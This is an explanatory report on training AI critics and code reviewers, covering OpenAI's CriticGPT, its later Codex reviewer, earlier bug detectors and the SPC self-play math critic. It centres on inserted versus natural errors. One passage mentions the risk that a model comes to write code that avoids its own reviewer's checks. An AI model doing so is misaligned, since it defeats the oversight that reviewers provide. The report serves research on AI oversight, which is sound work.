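Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's caution, which gave it much higher precision but somewhat lower recall, and to the smaller amount of computing power used to train it. So on natural bugs, training alone mainly taught the critic to make fewer false claims, and the search restored some of the coverage.

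### Did the inserted bugs help with natural ones?

Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both the inserted-bug and natural-bug test sets. This is the most direct evidence that tampered data made CriticGPT better at finding natural bugs. CriticGPT's wins alone do not show this, because it also trained on unmodified answers.

This is a strong hint of transfer, but people never judged these weaker critics. McAleese and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the questions they normally put to contractors, and thought the results too poor to justify human ratings. GPT-4 can probably tell whether a critique mentions a bug that has been described to it, but it is less clear that it can tell whether a critique has missed something else. Leaving out the tampered answers also removed more than half of the critique data, by the count from the previous section, and the paper does not mention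 replacing it, so the critics may be weaker partly because they had less data.

The team's explanation is that raters disagree more without a known bug. If that is right, the benefit came from knowing about a bug in advance, and it may not matter much that someone had inserted it. Natural bugs with good descriptions, like those in the detected set, might have worked as well or better. Such bugs are harder to collect, and OpenAI did not train a critic on them.

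The other evidence comes from a fairer comparison with ChatGPT. The production version had received far more data and computing power than CriticGPT, so the team trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as CriticGPT. They used the saved version of this model that caught the most inserted bugs, which should have helped it. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall than this model. This removes the earlier worry that CriticGPT had merely become more cautious, because a critic that only reported fewer problems would have lower recall.

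That comparison shows that training on OpenAI's critique data improved code review more than training on ordinary ChatGPT data did. It can't separate the effect of the inserted bugs from the effect of practice in writing critiques, which the less-trained ChatGPT didn't get. But the critics trained without tampering got that practice and still did badly. Together, the two experiments make it likely that training on tampered code helped critics find natural bugs, at least those that people can catch.

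### Errors the critic learned to leave out

McAleese and colleagues also checked whether progress at catching inserted bugs came with better critiques of natural ones, and found that the transfer was incomplete. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without search did better on inserted bugs than on detected natural ones. The team links this to CriticGPT's tendency to leave out errors that were rare among the inserted bugs.

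The training could cause this. A comment on an unusual type of error earns a higher reward only if contractors value it, and the serious problem in tampered code was usually something else. On average, such a comment would make the critique longer and might add a false claim, so dropping it would raise the reward, even if the same comment would often be right about code that nobody had tampered with.

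The paper does not list the types, but they probably include errors that are hard to insert into working code. A contractor editing a sorting function can easily reverse the order or make it fail on an empty list, but is less likely to turn it into a good solution to a problem the user didn't ask about. A model can easily produce that kind of error by misinterpreting the request.

The search improved results on both inserted and natural bugs, so the critic was still able to report some of the problems it had left out. When the search forced it to quote and comment on more code, its critiques covered more of the natural bugs. But the search chooses among critiques using a reward model trained largely on tampered code, and if that model scores a comment too low, the search will tend to discard it.

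### Hard competition problems

In a separate experiment, the team used programming-contest problems, where tests can establish whether a program is correct. For each problem, they kept sampling ChatGPT solutions until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

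The critiques did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reason was an imbalance in computing power, since ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem and the critic made only one at each critique. The critic was also an early version without search, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the finished CriticGPT would have done.

Still, these failures were natural, and the team had picked problems hard enough for people to struggle with, so they are closer than the detected set to the bugs that raters most need help with. The task also penalises false claims more heavily than most of the team's other tests. If the critic reports a bug in both solutions, the contractor has to work out which report is real, and a convincing hallucinated bug in the correct solution can lead them to choose the wrong one. On the other two sets, the contractor already knew about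 a bug and only had to judge the critiques.

### Answers that raters had called flawless

The test on supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers is closest to OpenAI's intended use, because it concerns errors that a rater had missed. Most of the answers were not code, so they were very different from CriticGPT's training data. The version without search wrote one critique for each of many answers. People downgraded 24% of the answers it flagged, compared with 6% in a separate exercise without critiques.

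The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so those figures do not show that it made people four times as good at finding flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic flags 250. If people downgrade 24% of those, they find 60 flawed answers. Second raters who read all 1,000 without critiques would downgrade 6%, also finding 60. People using the critic would have read a quarter as many answers and found the same number of flawed ones. If the critic had flagged 500, they would have found 120, twice as many. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many answers it flagged.

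The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to downgrade answers that deserved their rating. The team could have separated the effect of the critiques from the critic's choice of answers by giving the flagged answers to second raters without the critiques. If those raters had also downgraded about 24%, the critic would have helped by picking the right answers. If they had downgraded 6%, the critiques themselves would have caused the extra downgrades, whether or not the answers deserved them.

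When the team used the reward model's scores for critiques to decide which answers to check first, people found problems more often and saw fewer hallucinated ones, so choosing answers this way is useful in itself. The experiment also uncovered hundreds of errors that someone had overlooked. But it is weaker evidence that training on inserted bugs helps, because the team reports no comparison with ChatGPT as the critic. A general assistant might have spotted many of the same errors without being trained on tampered code.

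### What OpenAI left untested

OpenAI wanted better ratings to train better models, but McAleese and colleagues never trained ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. That would have meant running the whole process twice, with and without the critic, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, but noted that it might not, because a critic can correct some human biases while adding its own. Since every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes would be consistent, and a model can learn consistent mistakes through RLHF more easily than varied ones.

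The code in these tests was also short, with tampered answers averaging about 400 tokens, and the critic never had to follow a problem from one file to another. A person could point to and explain every test bug, whereas real bugs can involve many lines that each look reasonable. OpenAI adds that even an expert with a critic may not be able to judge a complex enough answer.

The team called the distributions of inserted and natural bugs "quite different" and proposed training models to insert the bugs, since the models' bugs might look more like the assistant's own. They also noted that software for finding bugs can help attackers, though they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to affect cybersecurity.

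### OpenAI's later code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI had a critic in everyday use on much larger programs. It is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Trębacz and colleagues, who described it that December, credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but say it was built for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. They trained it specifically for code review but do not say whether any of the training bugs were inserted.

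Their rule for when to comment gives a more exact version of the trade-off that CriticGPT's search controls. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. Suppose a real bug would cost a developer 60 minutes later, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing.

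As with CriticGPT, much of the benefit of specialised training was greater precision. People evaluated reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given a standard prompt and only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

The reviewer works on ordinary code, so its results concern natural errors. Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the current reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Its recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and fell faster on Codex's code when it used less computation.

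One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If the model does not know how a library behaves, it may write a bug and then fail to notice it. But the confirmed problems in Codex's code may simply have been harder, and the test contains no problems that the earlier reviewer missed. In a talk about the project, Trębacz also raised the risk that the model might come to write code that avoids its own checks.

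Developers' reactions suggest the same thing. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, which is a fair reading of a seven-point gap because the measure is so indirect. A developer may ignore a correct comment, or change harmless code to satisfy a wrong one. People may also care less about fixing code that an agent wrote for them in a few minutes.

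OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge the comments, but according to Trębacz they found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code, and several times dismissed a comment, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer had been correct. CriticGPT's raters had an easier task because the programs were short and they had a written description of the bug.

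OpenAI has relied on the reviewer more heavily in 2026. In a July post, it reported that the number of pull requests its staff submit each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, and explained how to give the reviewer written rules for a particular project. According to Vaughan's (2026) *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md*, OpenAI found that the reviewer caught 98% of the project-specific problems that experienced reviewers would notice when it had such rules, up from 58% when it didn't. A rule might state, for example, that every payment function must record the transaction. A critic could not learn this rule from training on bugs inserted into other programs, because code that breaks it would be fine elsewhere.

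The reviewer's mistakes can now also delay work directly. OpenAI sends every engineer's pull request through an AI security review, which can block a merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). The same summary reports that OpenAI's review models score as "superhuman" on its benchmarks for judging correctness and security.

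## Earlier bug detectors that failed on real code

CriticGPT's skill at finding inserted bugs carried over only partly to natural ones. A few years earlier, before developers used large language models as critics, researchers had a much worse version of this problem with smaller neural networks called bug detectors. They trained the detectors on correct code into which a program had inserted bugs by following rules. The detectors scored well on new bugs of the same kind, but when people ran them on real software, nearly all their warnings were false.

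### One changed token

The rules usually changed a single token. They replaced one variable with another (variable misuse), replaced an operator such as `<` with `>=`, or swapped two arguments of a function. Programmers make these mistakes too. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) gives an example from imgaug, an image-editing library. A condition there checks whether the horizontal shift `x_px` is below or above 0.0001, then whether the vertical shift `y_px` is below it, and then again whether `x_px`, rather than `y_px`, is above it.

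The last `x_px` should be `y_px`. The slip does no harm, because the first two comparisons check whether a number is below or above 0.0001, and almost every number is one or the other. The programmer probably meant to use −0.0001 in the first comparison. A rule that damages correct code one token at a time would not have produced both mistakes.

*DeepBugs* (2018) is an early example of training on inserted errors. To detect swapped arguments, it trained a small network to estimate the probability that a function call was wrong. The correct examples were calls from existing code, and the incorrect ones were the same calls with their arguments swapped. This takes even less work than OpenAI's tampering, since no person has to think of a bug or describe it, but the swapping rule isn't based on where programmers actually make mistakes.

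### Different bugs

He and colleagues measured how much that matters for variable misuse. They started from CuBERT, a language model with 340 million parameters trained on code, and fine-tuned it on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a randomly inserted bug. Then they gave it three tests:

| Test | Buggy functions | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | 336 | 336 | Close to perfect |
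| Natural bugs | 336 | The same 336 | Precision down 7%, recall down 56% |
| Natural bugs in realistic proportion | The same 336 | 61,539 | Precision of 3% |

The top two tests use the same correct functions and differ only in their bugs, which are inserted in one and natural in the other. The detector therefore raises the same false alarms in both, and its precision drops slightly on natural bugs only because it makes fewer correct reports. Recall drops much more, since the detector found nearly every inserted bug but missed more than half of the natural ones.

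### Rare bugs

The last test adds only correct code, so recall stays where it was, and the collapse in precision comes entirely from how rare bugs are. Precision depends on the mix of code as well as on the detector:

precision = (share buggy × recall) / (share buggy × recall + share correct × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1 function in 2,000 is buggy, a ratio that He and colleagues cite from an earlier count, and a detector finds 40% of buggy functions but wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. Among 200,000 functions, it would find 40 of the 100 buggy ones and wrongly flag 1,999 of the 199,900 correct ones. Its precision would be 40/2,039, or about 2%. On a balanced test with 100 buggy and 100 correct functions, the same detector would find 40 bugs and raise one false alarm, for a precision of about 98%.

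This detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 5,000 correct functions for at least half its warnings to be right on the realistic mix. A balanced test with a few hundred functions is too small to measure a rate that low.

Published results show the same arithmetic. When He and colleagues trained a detector only on inserted variable misuses, it found 119 of the 336 natural bugs. Its precision of 3.4% implies that it also flagged about 3,350 of the correct functions, or 5%. Even their realistic test is generous to the detector, with one bug in every 184 functions.

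Bugs are far more common than that in the chatbot code a critic reviews, so their rarity is less of a problem. But CriticGPT's two main test sets could not have shown the effect of rare bugs, because every answer in them had a known bug.

### Training in two phases

He and colleagues addressed both causes by training in two phases. In the first, the detector learned from about 150,000 inserted bugs of one type and as many correct functions. An extra term in the training loss pushed apart the detector's internal representations of a function's correct and damaged versions, which would otherwise be almost identical.

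In the second phase, the detector learned from natural bugs. The team searched the history of GitHub projects for changes that corrected one of these mistakes and used the version before each fix as the buggy example. This gave 626 variable misuses, 872 wrong operators and 469 swapped arguments for training. The team mixed them with between 73,000 and 119,000 correct functions from the same projects and reserved other projects for testing.

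With so few bugs, the correct functions could easily dominate the training. The team therefore used a focal loss for the decision between buggy and correct:

−(1 − p)² log p

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer. If p is 0.95, the factor in front shrinks the usual loss to 0.25% of its size. If p is 0.5, it leaves 25%. The detector thus learns mostly from functions it is unsure about.

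The team also trained detectors with one of the phases missing or changed. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on natural bugs in realistic proportion:

| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3% / 35% | 10% / 49% | 1% / 40% |
| Natural bugs only | 0% / 0% | 48% / 26% | 0% / 0% |
| Both mixed in one phase | 6% / 24% | 13% / 42% | 2% / 33% |
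| Two phases, both with inserted bugs | 36% / 6% | 27% / 6% | 44% / 8% |
| Two phases, inserted then natural | 65% / 14% | 52% / 44% | 74% / 6% |

When trained without inserted bugs, the variable-misuse detector classified every function as correct. A few hundred natural bugs among 119,000 examples were evidently too few to begin training with. Training on inserted and natural bugs together also failed, because the inserted bugs outnumbered the natural ones by more than 170 to 1.

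Much of the gain in precision came from training the detector on data where bugs were rare. For variable misuse, a second training phase with inserted bugs among many correct functions raised precision from 3% to 36%. Using natural bugs in that phase instead raised it to 65% and more than doubled recall. The proportion of buggy functions was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the detector learned something from natural bugs that it had not learned from inserted ones.

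Two-phase training greatly reduced recall, though. The two-phase detector found 46 of the 336 variable misuses, compared with 119 for the one trained only on inserted bugs, but it raised about 25 false alarms instead of 3,350. To test whether the improvement came only from reporting fewer bugs, He and colleagues varied the reporting threshold and computed average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. For variable misuse and wrong operators, average precision was three to four times as high with two-phase training as with training on inserted bugs alone or on the mixture. For swapped arguments, two-phase training had no clear advantage, so reporting fewer bugs may explain most of the improvement there.

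They then ran the detectors on other GitHub projects and inspected 100 warnings of each type. For variable misuse, 50 were bugs, 10 were matters of code quality, such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were matters of code quality. Many of these warnings concerned `==` in comparisons with `None`, which Python programmers consider bad style. Programmers often fix this, so it appeared in the natural examples the detector learned from. Natural examples collected this way reflect what programmers choose to correct, which includes matters of style as well as bugs.

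### Letting a model choose the bugs

A year earlier, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, had tried to make the inserted bugs better. Their system, BugLab, trains two models against each other. A selector chooses which edit to make to a piece of code, and a detector tries to locate and undo it. The goal is

max over selectors, min over detectors: average loss of the detector on the selector's bugs

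The selector proposes five edits to each function, though even one short function in the paper allows 63. The detector trains on the original and the edited versions, and the selector then trains to choose the edits that were hardest for the detector.

Inserting harder bugs, chosen by a trained selector instead of at random, helped a little. One version of the detector located and repaired 24.2% of natural bugs, up from 21.2%, while its score on random bugs hardly changed. The best version still located far more of the randomly inserted bugs (81.1%) than of the 2,374 natural bugs that the team had collected from Python packages (33.5%).

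Allamanis and colleagues also inspected 1,000 of the detector's warnings about popular packages, and only 19 were real bugs. Many of the false warnings concerned numbers or true/false settings. For example, the selector could create a "bug" by changing the number of times a program retries a network request, although either number would be fine. Some edits did not change the program's behaviour at all, so the detector was learning to flag correct code.

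The selector also favoured some types of bug over others. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its bugs and 12% of the natural ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7% and 17%. The team concluded that BugLab's bugs are "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic." OpenAI's contractors similarly had to insert bugs that would fool a critic, but they could reject harmless edits.

He and colleagues later added their second phase to a detector trained with BugLab. For wrong operators, precision rose from 3% to 52% while recall fell from 56% to 32%. For variable misuse, precision reached 67%, but the detector made only three reports, two of them correct, when there were 336 bugs to find.

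In *DeepMutants* (2021), detectors did best on the kind of inserted bug they had trained on, and training on more realistic edits improved results on natural bugs by 5.82%. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) reports that further training on real bug fixes nearly doubled a detector's success at locating natural bugs but left it worse than most of its rivals on inserted ones. A test made of inserted bugs would therefore have ranked this detector near the bottom, even though it was better at locating natural bugs.

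Making inserted bugs hard to detect is fairly easy. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model edit only the statements that received the least attention from a detector. Detectors missed these bugs up to 40.53% more often than bugs from two other methods. The bugs make a hard test, but where programmers make mistakes doesn't depend on a detector's attention.

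### Inserted bugs can be easier for any tool

Even a tool that was never trained on inserted bugs can do better on them than on natural ones. Fuzzers look for security flaws by running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the inserted bugs but none of the 50 publicly recorded natural ones.

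Bundt and colleagues suggest that the bugs' location was responsible. The usual insertion tool runs a program on a sample input and places bugs in code that this run reaches, so they lie close to the path that ordinary inputs take. Natural bugs that survive until someone records them tend to lie further from that path. A gap between a detector's results on inserted and natural bugs therefore does not always mean that it has memorised its training data.

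### What changed with language models

Current language models don't depend on a particular set of inserted bugs. They are trained on a great deal of code, and they can compare a program with its specification and explain a problem in words that someone can check. Most of the recent comparisons use general models with no special training on inserted bugs, so they show whether inserted bugs make a fair test, not whether training on them transfers to real bugs.

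Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, tested older and newer models on crash bugs in Java. They used a language model to generate 4,275 pairs of buggy and repaired methods from real examples, then trained smaller models on the pairs. When shown both versions of a real method, these models picked the buggy one 70–75% of the time. Always picking the shorter version was right 84.7% of the time, because repairs usually add a check. On the 36 pairs where the repair added no length, the trained models fell to about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got more than 94% right, so the newer models were evidently not relying on length.

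When shown only one version of a method, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about 69% of the time. They recognised only 41.2% of the repaired methods as sound, so false alarms were still the main weakness. The smaller models did poorly on single methods even after training on real bugs, so inserted bugs were not the cause. A method alone often doesn't show, for instance, whether a value can be missing, because that depends on the code that calls it.

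### A 92% fall on real pull requests

A June 2026 comparison suggests that the gap between performance on inserted bugs and on real code has not narrowed. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 small changes with inserted bugs and on 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests, a drop of 92%. The other four models' scores dropped by 94–99%.

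Kumar is at the University of Illinois, Bararia at Columbia University and Raj at VibeOps, which makes an automated code-review product. The study was part of the VibeOps project and used that product's prompt. The company therefore has an interest in the results, although such low scores do little to promote AI review.

The size of the changes is a more serious problem. The median inserted-bug sample had 5 lines and the median real one had 117. No inserted-bug sample was longer than 40 lines, and by Kumar and colleagues' counts only two of the real ones were under 50. They call size the dominant predictor of performance, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the bugs' origin, because comparing small changes with large ones in their data is nearly the same as comparing inserted bugs with real ones.

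The labels are also doubtful. The real samples were pull requests that fixed bugs, and a program marked as the bug any lines that the fix had removed or changed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of those lines may have been changed only to tidy the code. They do not describe reversing the fixes. If the models saw the pull requests as submitted, they were reviewing repaired code, and a good reviewer would have had little to report.

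Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.364 on another benchmark, which used 50 different real pull requests and correct comments that people selected. That is far below 0.847 but more than five times its score on the automatically labelled set, so much of the 92% drop probably comes from how the team built the test.

### A comparison on the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) removes most of these differences. It uses 42 short designs written in a language for describing computer chips. Each has a specification, a correct version, a version with one inserted error, and a version that a language model got wrong while trying to follow the specification. Twelve models reviewed the versions one at a time. They missed natural bugs in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and inserted ones in 9 of 504 (1.8%).

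The models missed natural bugs about three times as often as inserted ones, though they caught nearly all of both kinds. Ten of the twelve models missed natural bugs more often. But with only 42 designs, no single model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, and several models may have missed the same few difficult bugs. The inserted bugs were also simple changes, such as a swapped operator, and were probably easier to find than those OpenAI's contractors wrote.

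False alarms were a much bigger problem than missed bugs. On the full set of 114 designs, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions. If only 1 design in 2,000 had a bug, even a 2% false alarm rate would give a precision of under 3%, about the same as the detectors of 2022. Such a reviewer is better suited to first drafts written by language models, which contain far more bugs than that.

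Some of these false alarms are easy to prevent. With the standard prompt, which asks for a verdict and then a short reason, GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of correct designs. When Mahmud asked it to trace the logic before giving its verdict, it rejected only 19%, though it also missed more bugs. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict did not help. The written explanations were also useful for checking the successes. Across all the models, 94% of correct detections named the actual defect. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy designs but explained only 41% correctly, so a test that recorded only verdicts would have overstated how well it found bugs.

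Larger changes remain harder. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) contains 174 pull requests that introduced a bug someone later fixed. The best systems tested, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of those bugs, though newer models may do better. None of the eight models in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests, and all eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues, however, found that access to the whole codebase considerably helped OpenAI's reviewer, which was trained for the task and could search for what it needed. The *SWE-PRBench* models were instead given a fixed selection of text.

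## A model trained to insert errors into mathematical reasoning

OpenAI paid people to insert bugs, and McAleese and colleagues proposed that models could do the work instead. In *SPC* (short for Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for mathematics. One language model, the inserter, rewrites a correct step of a solution so that it is wrong, and a second model, the critic, tries to catch the error. Both models then train on the outcome, so the errors should get harder to catch as the critic improves. BugLab worked similarly, but its selector could only pick from a list of possible edits, while SPC's inserter can write any text.

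### Learning to make mistakes

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Chen and colleagues used PRM800K to teach one copy to insert errors. PRM800K is an OpenAI dataset of 800,000 reasoning steps that a GPT model wrote and people labelled as right or wrong. It contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution.

The team showed GPT-4 both the correct step and the incorrect one and asked it to explain how someone could turn the first into the second, without revealing that it had seen the incorrect step. GPT-4 first had to choose one of five error types: a logical error, a calculation error, a misunderstood condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. The team then trained the inserter to imitate 13,000 of these rewrites.

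The wrong steps in these pairs are natural errors, which the inserter first learned to reproduce. The earlier bug detectors learned instead from errors made by fixed rules. A rule that alters a number in a sum, for example, would produce only calculation errors. Starting from natural errors should reduce the distribution shift, at least for models that make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

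The critic's training also started with human labels. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, wrote long critiques of steps from PRM800K, and GPT-4o shortened them. The team kept 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels, about 57% of them on wrong steps, and trained the critic to imitate them. Each critique describes the solution so far, discusses its last step and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

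### Checking an inserted error with a solver

A model asked to insert an error may write something harmless, as BugLab sometimes did. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had a model called the solver finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They chose this over having another model judge the altered steps, because the judge's biases would get into the data. An inserted error counts only if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the altered step.

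Consider an invented problem: a coat costs $84 after a 30% discount, so what was the original price?

| Version | Step | What the solver might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The sale price is 70% of the original price, so 0.7x = 84. | Gets $120 every time |
| Alteration A | The discount was 30% of $84, so add $25.20 to the sale price. | Gets $109.20 every time |
| Alteration B | The sale price is 70% of the original price, so x = 84 ÷ 0.7 = 12. | Sometimes notices that the coat can't have cost less before the discount, and corrects the division |

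Alteration A passes the check, but Alteration B fails it if the solver recovers even once, although the division is plainly wrong and a critic should report it.

### Errors the filter leaves out

The filter discards any error that the solver can recover from or that does not affect the final answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives an example of the second kind. A model has to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. It cancels x − 1 from the top and bottom and gets 5, the expected answer, but at x = 1 the cancellation means dividing by zero. A solver that continued from this step would get 5 every time, so the filter would discard the error. Leaving out such errors would be a serious omission for proofs, where the reasoning matters more than a final number.

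The data also contains few errors on hard problems. Chen and colleagues dropped problems that the solver never solved in four attempts, and took about 90% of their data from problems it solved once or twice. If a solver usually fails a problem but succeeds 75% of the time from a particular step, that step probably comes after the hard part. So the filter probably lets through few errors in the hard part, where people would most want a critic's help.

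The filter can also accept a step that isn't wrong. A true but unhelpful step may send the solver on a long detour, and the solver may also fail by chance. If it makes four attempts and has a 30% chance of success on each, it fails all four with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A critic that rightly judged such a step correct would lose the round.

What counts as an error also depends on the solver, because better solvers recover from more mistakes. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes training a solver to recover after a model makes a mathematical statement in a partial solution false. The filter would throw out many genuine errors if it used a solver trained this way.

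Formal logic allows a more direct check. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* used a theorem prover to test whether an altered conclusion still followed from the earlier steps, and rejected the alteration if it did. This method keeps errors that would not have changed the answer, but it only works for reasoning that can be written as formal rules.

### The contest

For each round, Chen and colleagues took correct solutions from three solvers and picked a step at random for the inserter to alter. The critic then judged a mix of unaltered correct steps and alterations that had passed the filter. If the critic caught an error, it received +1 and the inserter received −1. If the critic missed the error, the rewards were reversed. The inserter also lost if its alteration failed the filter.

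The inserter's training data contained 2,000 alterations that failed the filter, 2,000 that the critic caught and 2,000 that fooled the critic. When the team left out those that failed the filter, only 12.1% of the inserter's later attempts passed it, compared with 21.5% before the contest began. Without the penalty for failing the filter, the inserter evidently got worse at making real errors.

As with CriticGPT, the training favours outputs that earn more than expected, here measured by their advantage:

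advantage = reward − average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The last term penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. Half of the critic's examples were wins and half were losses, so the average reward was zero, and each example counted as +1 or −1 before the penalty.

The critic did better when the team had it write four critiques of each altered step and paired right verdicts with wrong ones on the same step. After one round of training, it scored 76.8% on ProcessBench, one of the tests described below, compared with 75.0% without the pairs.

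However, the critic's reward depends only on its verdict. A critique that rejects a wrong step for a mistaken reason earns the same +1 as one that explains the error. Nobody checked whether the critiques mentioned the inserted error, as CriticGPT's contractors did with inserted bugs. The tests also count only verdicts, so they don't measure how often the explanations were right.

### Results on natural errors

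Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of model-written steps that people had labelled. ProcessBench supplied 3,400 steps by 12 models, on problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The PRM800K test set supplied 1,341 pairs of right and wrong steps. DeltaBench supplied 1,542 steps from models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write much longer reasoning than the critic had seen in training.

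Each set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. The score averages the share of correct steps the critic accepts and the share of wrong steps it catches, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any training | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| After training on human-labelled steps | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
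| After one round of the contest | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |

The final critic beat every baseline, including the DeepSeek model that drafted its first training critiques and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a model specialised in scoring mathematical steps. These baselines are old, so it is more useful to compare the critic before and after the contest. The critic got better at finding natural errors in all three tests, although the contest contained only inserted ones.

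On DeltaBench, though, the model's recall of wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, and its whole gain came from accepting more correct steps, 68.2% compared with 45.9% before. Although it missed more errors, as CriticGPT sometimes did without its search procedure, it got better at telling right steps from wrong ones. Withdrawing enough of its earlier objections at random to reach the new false-alarm rate would have lowered its recall further, to about 38%.

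One possible reason is that the wrong steps in the contest all came from the inserter, while the correct ones came from the solvers. A critic that relied partly on traces of the inserter's writing would not find them in DeltaBench, so it would accept more steps, both correct and wrong. But those traces are also absent from PRM800K, where recall of wrong steps rose slightly, from 74.2% to 76.9%, and acceptance of correct steps rose from 67.8% to 74.8%. The critic therefore can't have learned mainly to detect those traces.

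The critic would still raise too many false alarms on long reasoning. On DeltaBench, it rejected 31.8% of correct steps. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, it would catch about 53 of them and reject about 286 correct ones, for a precision of about 16%.

The team also used the critic to guide solvers, which had up to five attempts to rewrite any step the critic rejected. On 500 competition problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 47.0% to 54.5% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's from 78.0% to 83.0%. The comparison doesn't include the critic from before the contest, so it can't show how much the inserted errors contributed.

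### Why the opponent's strength mattered

After the first round of the contest, the critic had improved much more than the inserter, which won only 13.2% of their games. Chen and colleagues then trained on a mixture of data from these games and the first round, but the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, which reversed most of its earlier gain.

They then matched the improved inserter against the original critic, and the inserter won 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on data from this match and the first round produced the final score of 77.7%. The 0.9-point gain over the first round could be chance in a test of 3,400 steps, but the 4.8-point drop from the lopsided match is too large to be chance.

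Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted because it had little left to learn from an opponent it nearly always beat. Bad labels may have made this worse, since they account for a larger share of the critic's recorded mistakes as it improves. Suppose that 5 in every 100 alterations that pass the filter are actually correct, and that the critic rightly accepts them. Those count as wins for the inserter. They would make up about 15% of the inserter's wins if it won 32.5% of the time, but about 38% if it won 13.2% of the time.

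The inserter also improved unevenly. Over the experiment, the share of its alterations that passed the filter rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. Its success rate at fooling the original critic rose from 20.6% to 32.5%, then fell to 30.3% after its second round of training.

A later project in a different field shows that an error detector can get worse if the model writing the errors doesn't improve. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find claims that a source document does not support. It learned first from human-labelled errors, then from errors written by a generator. When the generator also trained, the detector's score on a collection of 11 tests rose from 82.5 to 84.4 over two rounds. When the generator was frozen, the detector reached 83.3 after one round and then fell to 73.6, even though it had the same amount of reinforcement learning.

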